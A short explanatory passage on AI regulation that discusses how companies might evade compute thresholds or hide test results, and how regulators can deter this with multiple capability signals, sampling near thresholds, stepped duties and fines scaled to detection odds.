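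Staying under a compute threshold is legal and sometimes harmless, since a company that trains a weaker model has reduced the danger. It becomes a problem when the company keeps the model equally capable and lowers only the measured compute. Regulators can make this harder by using several signals, because a distilled model with little training compute may still score highly on a capability test. They can also look for clusters of models just below the threshold and test a random sample of them. Duties that rise in small steps help too, because a company gains less by avoiding each one.

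Penalties for hiding a test result have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If concealment saves the example company $40 million and the regulator detects it a quarter of the time, the fine must exceed $160 million to deter it. A fine of 3% of the company's $400 million turnover would be only $12 million, so to deter concealment the regulator would also need to inspect test records itself and be able to keep the model off the market.
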